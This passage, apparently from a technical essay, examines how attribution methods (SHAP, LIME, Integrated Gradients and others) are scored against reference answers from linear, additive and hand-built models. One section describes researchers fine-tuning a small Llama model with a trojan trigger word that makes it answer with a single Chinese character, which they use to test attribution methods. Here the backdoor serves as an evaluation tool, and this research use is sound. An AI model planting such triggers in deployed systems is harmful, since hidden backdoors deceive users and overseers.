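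If the regression and the model's report still disagree, the evaluator can look for a choice on which they predict different answers. Suppose the regression gives X + 2Y and the report gives 2X + Y. If one option has X = 2 and Y = 0 and another has X = 0 and Y = 1.5, the regression's weights predict that the model will pick the second, while the reported weights predict the first. A few dozen choices of this kind would be better evidence of which weights are right than thousands on which both sets agree.

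## Whether results on linear models carry over

People rarely need an attribution method to explain a linear regression, since they can read its coefficients. Evaluators test methods on regressions because they hope the results will hold for neural networks and other models that people can't read this way. The usual argument is that a method that fails on a simple model can't be trusted on a complicated one. Rahnama and colleagues relied on it when they presented their forty-dataset comparison as a sanity check. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, apply it to additive models, which add up separate functions of one or a few features. They argue that if a method does badly on those, nobody should expect it to do well on a typical neural network, which has more interactions between features.

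### When a failure carries over

The argument for applying linear-model results to other models holds when a method fails at its own task. A method meant to work for any model has to work for a linear one, and a bug in its code will often remain when the model changes.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) found a bug in Captum, the library behind several of the scores discussed earlier. They tested its version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. The model was a linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities. Some features added the same amount to every class's score, so they could not affect the probabilities and should have had attributions of zero. DeepLIFT gave them a mean squared attribution of 62.9. They traced this to Captum applying a normalisation step to the probabilities,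 whereas the original DeepLIFT paper recommends applying it to the scores before the softmax. With the step in the right place, the error fell to zero. Many neural classifiers also end in a softmax, so the bug could affect their attributions too.

In Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, SHAP returned contributions but was scored against coefficients. Its low scores on logistic regressions therefore don't show a malfunction that could reappear on a neural network.

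An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by working out what the method should return under its own definition. For the three-feature model used earlier, SHAP with a mean baseline should return (0.4, −0.5, 0). A program that returns this is working, although its rank correlation with the coefficients is only 0.5. A program that returns (0.4, 0.5, 0) has a fault, which the evaluator should find before running the program on a larger model.

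Even a real fault in a program may not carry over to other kinds of data. If the program mixes up the columns that stand for categories such as type of housing, it will score badly on loan data, but it might still work correctly on images, which have no such columns.

### Saturation

It is much easier to show that a method can succeed on linear models and fail elsewhere. The gradient equals the coefficients of every linear model, but it fails on the earlier example of a function that levels off, f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0. Researchers call this levelling off saturation. A bank's score might saturate in the same way, rising with income only up to some limit.

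The table compares the methods at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, on a linear function, on the saturating one, and on a threshold:

| | f = x | f = min(x, 1) | f = 1 if x > 1, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output from the baseline | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give the same attributions on every linear model, so testing on linear models can't show which is better. On min(x, 1), Gradient × Input misses the entire effect of x when x > 1, because the gradient there is zero. Integrated Gradients misses the entire effect on a threshold function, because the slope is zero everywhere along the path except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

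The gradient of 0 still correctly describes the effect of a small change in x. In a linear model, the total effect is the slope times the distance from the baseline, so either can be computed from the other. With saturation, the slope no longer determines the total effect, so a method's success at measuring slopes is no evidence that it can measure total effects.

Linear models also hide the effect of a method's settings. SmoothGrad returns a linear model's coefficient at any noise level, so an evaluator can't use such a model to find a good level. For the nonlinear function min(x, 1) at x = 2, SmoothGrad returns about 0.16 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and practically 0 if the standard deviation is 0.1, the value that Agarwal and colleagues use.

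Logistic regression saturates if the method explains the probability, but every feature's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of features stays the same. In a neural network, one feature can saturate while another doesn't, which can change the ranking.

Linear models have no interactions, so the disagreements over how to divide them, as with x1 · x2, don't arise. A procedure could in principle check whether a model is linear, return the coefficients if it is, and return random numbers otherwise. It would get a perfect score against the coefficients of every linear model.

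### Additive models with curves and interactions

Testing methods on nonlinear models requires another source of correct answers. Carmichael and Scheirer used models whose output is a sum of effects. An effect can be any function of one feature, such as x2², or of several, such as x1 · x4. The value of each effect at the input is the correct answer, just as w_i x_i can be for a linear model.

The methods in the study return one number per feature and none for the joint effect of several features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group effects that share features and compare totals. For the model x2² + x1 · x4, they compare a method's number for x2 with x2², and the sum of its numbers for x1 and x4 with x1 · x4.

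They generated 2,000 formulas at random, with up to 1,024 features, and ran five methods on them. Besides LIME and SHAP, these were:

- partial dependence, which sets one feature to a given value in every row of the data and averages the model's outputs
- MAPLE, which fits a linear model to the rows that a random forest treats as similar to the input
- SHAPR, a version of conditional SHAP

Errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions, and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors overall.

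The averages for LIME and SHAP cover different sets of formulas. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. It usually failed because its altered inputs fell where the formula had no value. LIME seems to improve as features are added, but Carmichael and Scheirer attribute this to LIME succeeding only on the simpler of the large formulas. The averages may therefore understate SHAP's lead.

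They also trained two kinds of additive model on real data: generalised additive models, which add up smooth curves, and neural networks with the same additive structure. The table shows the cosine distance from the reference, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 0 is a perfect score:

| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
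| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | Additive curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| HELOC | Additive curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| HELOC | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

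How simple a model seems is not a reliable guide to how well a method will explain it. LIME, MAPLE and partial dependence all did worse on the additive curves than on the neural network for the same data, though most people would call the network more complicated. On COMPAS, LIME's error was 0.781 on the curves and 0.062 on the network, so using the first to predict the second would have been far too pessimistic.

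### Did the conversions favour SHAP?

Carmichael and Scheirer reject raw coefficients as a reference for LIME and SHAP, and convert the methods' outputs into contributions before scoring them. LIME standardises the features, so they divide each of its coefficients by the feature's standard deviation and multiply by the feature's value. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so they add back each effect's true average, taken from the model's formula.

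Both conversions give w_i x_i on a linear model, but they favour SHAP on curved models. Suppose a house-price model adds two curves. Their values average 5 and 3 across the data, and are 5.2 and 2.9 for one house.

| Method | Output | After conversion | Cosine distance from (5.2, 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | (0.2, −0.1) | (5.2, 2.9) | 0 |
| A broken method that always returns zeros, converted like SHAP | (0, 0) | (5, 3) | 0.0005 |
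| Partial dependence | (8.2, 7.9) | none | 0.033 |

The broken method scores almost perfectly because the conversion supplies nearly the whole answer. Partial dependence scores worse because each of its numbers includes the average of the other curve. Subtracting the average price of 8 from both numbers would give exactly the SHAP values, (0.2, −0.1).

Carmichael and Scheirer describe no such correction for partial dependence. Their models for the Boston and COMPAS data had few interactions, and without interactions SHAP and partial dependence differ only by this constant. Much of the gap between 0.340 and 0.001 on the Boston curves therefore probably comes from how the two methods are defined. Carmichael and Scheirer do mention that some of the recovered curves had the right shape but the wrong height.

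LIME has a similar disadvantage. If a feature's effect is x² and the input is 3, a close local fit is the line 6x − 9. The conversion multiplies the slope by the input value and gets 18, but the true effect is 9. The difference comes from the line's intercept, −9, which the conversion doesn't assign to any feature.

The true averages also contain information that a user of a black box couldn't have. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from the other leaves every prediction unchanged, so the user can't tell from the outputs how the constant is divided between the curves. SHAP got that division from the formula, but LIME, MAPLE and partial dependence didn't.

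Grouping the effects helps SHAP too. SHAP divides each joint effect, measured from its average, among the features involved, and the shares add up to the whole. Since the test compares only group totals, exact SHAP values with matching averages would get a perfect score on all 2,000 formulas, however SHAP divided the interactions. SHAP's growing errors must therefore come from estimating the values or the averages. These errors matter in practice, because users also have to rely on estimates, but they don't show whether SHAP divides interactions sensibly.

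Some of the other failures were genuine. One neural network's price predictions depended on a column calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town. MAPLE failed to detect this effect, so a user who trusted it would have missed the model's use of race. No shift by a constant could correct this error.

### Networks built by hand

For most of their tests, Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network isolates one behaviour, as a unit test in software checks one function. The simplest computes a weighted sum. In another, a categorical feature determines the weight of a numerical one, as when salary matters more for older applicants than younger ones. In a third, one feature cancels another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative.

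For the reference, they set features to zero and record how the output changes. These are the mean squared errors:

| Method | Weighted sum | Category changes the weight | One feature cancels another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 |
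| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| LIME, with a lasso penalty | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

The scores on the weighted sum are practically useless for predicting the other scores. Five methods score zero on the weighted sum, but their errors in the last column range from 0.055 to 0.470.

Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling are two ways of estimating the same Shapley values, so the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 is almost certainly estimation error. Kernel SHAP's regression fits a linear model perfectly, so a small sample of feature combinations gives the exact answer. When the model has interactions, the estimate depends on which combinations are sampled. A user who chose the sample size by testing on a linear model could easily choose one that is much too small for a model with interactions.

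The comparison between different kinds of method is harder to interpret, because the reference depends on the order in which Lee and colleagues remove the features. Suppose a salary of 2 has a weight of 3 for older applicants and 1 for younger ones, with "younger" coded as zero. For an older applicant the output is 6. They remove the salary first, which takes the output from 6 to 0, and then the age category, which changes nothing, so the reference is 6 for salary and 0 for age category, or (6, 0). If they had removed the category first, the output would have fallen from 6 to 2 and then from 2 to 0, and the reference would have been (2, 4). Shapley values average the two orders and give (4, 2), which counts as an error under either reference.

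In the cancellation test, Lee and colleagues remove features in the opposite order. Suppose a feature would add 6 to the output, but another feature cancels it, so the output is 0. Removing the cancelling feature first raises the output to 6, and removing the other then lowers it to 0. The reference is therefore 6 for the cancelled feature and −6 for the cancelling one, while the Shapley values are 3 and −3. The gradient methods return zero for both because the hidden neuron's gradient is zero, which Lee and colleagues treat as a known weakness of such methods. But if they had removed the cancelled feature first, as they removed salary first in the other test, neither removal would have changed the output. The reference would have been 0 for both features, and the gradient methods would have scored perfectly.

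There is a good case for (6, −6), since a doctor would want to know that the drug is masking something. But that is a judgement about what users need, and it can't be derived from the network's weights. In a linear model the order makes no difference, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose.

Another test, for features where zero is informative, such as a heart rate of zero, has a more basic problem. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature a nonzero attribution, but they compute the reference by comparing the output with the output after setting the feature to zero. If the feature is already zero, the two outputs are the same, so the reference is zero.

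A hand-built network may not resemble a trained one, even when we know exactly how it works, so a weakness that looks severe in it may be milder in practice. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the cancellation data, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over several neurons, so its gradients vanish less often.

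The scores for trained networks may be misleading, however, because the reference still comes from the hand-built network. A trained network that predicts almost as well might arrive at its predictions differently.

### Rules planted in the data

Lukas Faber and co-authors raised this objection in 2021 about explanations of graph neural networks. An evaluator can invent a rule, generate data from it and train a model on the data, but the model may not follow the rule. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with four features, A, B, C and D. The labels depend only on A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, so a model can be very accurate while using C and D. If an attribution method correctly reports that the model uses C and D, the evaluator will count this as a mistake.

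The objection applies to XAI-Bench, a 2021 benchmark that generates tables from common statistical distributions and derives its reference attributions from those distributions. Agarwal and colleagues cite Faber's argument against the benchmark and offer their own data generator, SynthGauss, as a solution.

SynthGauss generates widely separated clusters of points. The benchmark uses ten clusters and 20 features, and the features are independent within each cluster. Each cluster has its own labelling rule. Each feature has a 25% chance of affecting the label in that cluster, and those that do get random weights between −1 and 1. The list of these features is the reference for every point in the cluster.

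Agarwal and colleagues support the design with a theorem that the most accurate model follows each cluster's rule if the features are independent, the clusters are well separated, and the features within each cluster have a clear ranking. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the features differently from the rule, one could build a more accurate model with the right ranking.

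The main text makes the stronger claim that any accurate model will follow the rule. Suppose a cluster's label depends on whether 0.9·x1 + 0.05·x2 is above zero, where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables. A model that ignores x2 gets 98% of the labels right. Most people would call that model accurate, but a faithful attribution for it gives x2 zero, while x2 counts as relevant in the reference. Lee and colleagues make the same general point, that the guarantee doesn't extend to the imperfect models that training produces.

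Even the narrower theorem doesn't quite fit the generator, because it assumes that the features are independent across the whole dataset. The clusters' centres lie along different axes, 6 units from the origin, so a point with x1 near 6 probably has x2 near 0. A model also has to use those features to determine which cluster's rule applies. Changing x1 from 6 to 0 can therefore move a point out of its cluster and change the prediction, even if that cluster's rule doesn't use x1. SHAP with a zero baseline could correctly give x1 some credit, but that credit would count as an error against the reference.

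Zhou and co-authors planted features in existing datasets instead. For example, an evaluator can assign labels to photographs by coin flip and then add a watermark to those labelled 1. Nothing else in a photograph now predicts its label, so a model that labels new photographs with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. This answers Faber's objection much better, because the model's accuracy is direct evidence of what it uses. But the accuracy doesn't show which part of the watermark the model uses, or determine how much credit each pixel should get. If the mark is a red circle, the model might respond only to the colour, or only to one edge.

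The evidence is weaker without the coin flips. Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and measured the share of attribution that fell on the object. With balanced backgrounds, the share was about 95% for a convolutional network and about 70% for a vision transformer, which can combine information from anywhere in the image. The methods may work less well on transformers, or the transformer may have used the background more. When certain objects appeared mostly on certain backgrounds, the convolutional network's share fell to about 50%. A faithful method should probably get this lower score, because the network had learned to rely on the background. To interpret the score, the evaluator has to know what the model learned, which the reference was supposed to provide.

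### Trojan triggers

An evaluator can also train a conspicuous rule into a model. Security researchers call such a rule a trojan or backdoor. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. The right attribution then seems obvious, since the trigger causes the response.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They also made a second version that responds to the trigger more reliably but lost much of its general ability. The scores roughly measure how much of the attribution goes to the trigger word, with 1 as the best result:

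| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing words one at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The planted rule is the same in both models, yet the scores are very different. The method in the first row removes a word and records the change in the output. This is a direct measurement, so its score of 0.078 suggests that removing other words also changed the first model's output considerably. If so, the trigger should not get all the credit, and the low scores partly reflect an inaccurate reference.

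The methods ranked in the same order for both models, which Lee and colleagues consider noteworthy. The ranking therefore seems more dependable than the scores. However, it partly reflects the test, because removing one word is very close to what "the trigger causes the response" means.

### References from the trained model

Faber's objection does not apply if the evaluator takes the reference from the trained model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) do this in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* by changing one component of the input and recording the change in the model's output.

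Their image test uses silhouettes of artificial birds made up of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. In deletion tests on ordinary photographs, removing a part usually produces an image unlike those in the training data. The scheme that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on avoids this problem by training on birds with missing parts as well.

The model doesn't have to be accurate. In a test with time series made by tracing the birds' outlines, the classifier reached an F1 score of only 0.63 (1 would be perfect), so it clearly hadn't learned the rule for telling the birds apart very well. But how removing a wing affects its output is still a fact about the classifier, whatever it learned.

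This approach can't determine which change to make. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a neural network on three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They get the reference by lowering one feature by a single step. They see it as an advantage that this requires no baseline and never produces an impossible input.

However, the change in output over such a small step is almost exactly 0.01 times the slope, so the reference is in effect the gradient. The scores on their similarity measure, where 1 is best, reflect this:

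| Method | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE, a method based on decision rules | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient scores best for much the same reason that it does when the reference is the coefficients of a logistic regression, even though the explained model is now a neural network. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, lowering x to 1.99 doesn't change the output, so this reference would assign x an attribution of 0, and the 1 from Integrated Gradients would count as an error. If the researchers had set each feature to zero instead of changing it slightly, the reference would have been 1.

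The bird tests make large changes by removing whole parts, and the gradient has no such advantage there. On the silhouettes, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT tied for the best similarity at 0.380, with the gradient at 0.378 and LIME last at 0.293. On the time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and records how the output changes, came first with 0.522. Removing one part at a time still gives each part full credit for any joint effect, as with x1 · x2, so a method that divides joint effects would score lower here even if it worked perfectly.

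### What each reference establishes

The references differ in what the evaluator knows for certain and in whether that knowledge is about the model being explained.

| Reference | What the evaluator knows for certain | Which model it is about | What the evaluator still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients or contributions of the explained linear model | The complete formula | The explained model | Which of the two the method should return, and that results carry over to nonlinear models |
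| Coefficients of a separate regression | The regression's formula | The regression | That the explained model behaves like the regression |
| Effects in an additive model (Carmichael and Scheirer) | The total of each group of effects | The explained model | How to divide constants between effects and joint effects between features |
| Hand-built network (Lee and colleagues) | Every weight | The explained model | The baseline, the order of removal, and that trained networks behave similarly |
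| Rule that generated the data (XAI-Bench, SynthGauss) | How the labels came about | None, only the data | That the trained model follows the rule |
| Planted feature with random labels | That an accurate model must use the feature | The explained model | Which part of the feature it uses, and how much credit each part deserves |
| Trojan trigger | That the trigger sets off the response | The explained model | That the rest of the input deserves no credit |
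| Changes to the trained model's inputs (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | The effect of one specific change | The explained model | That this change is the one users care about |
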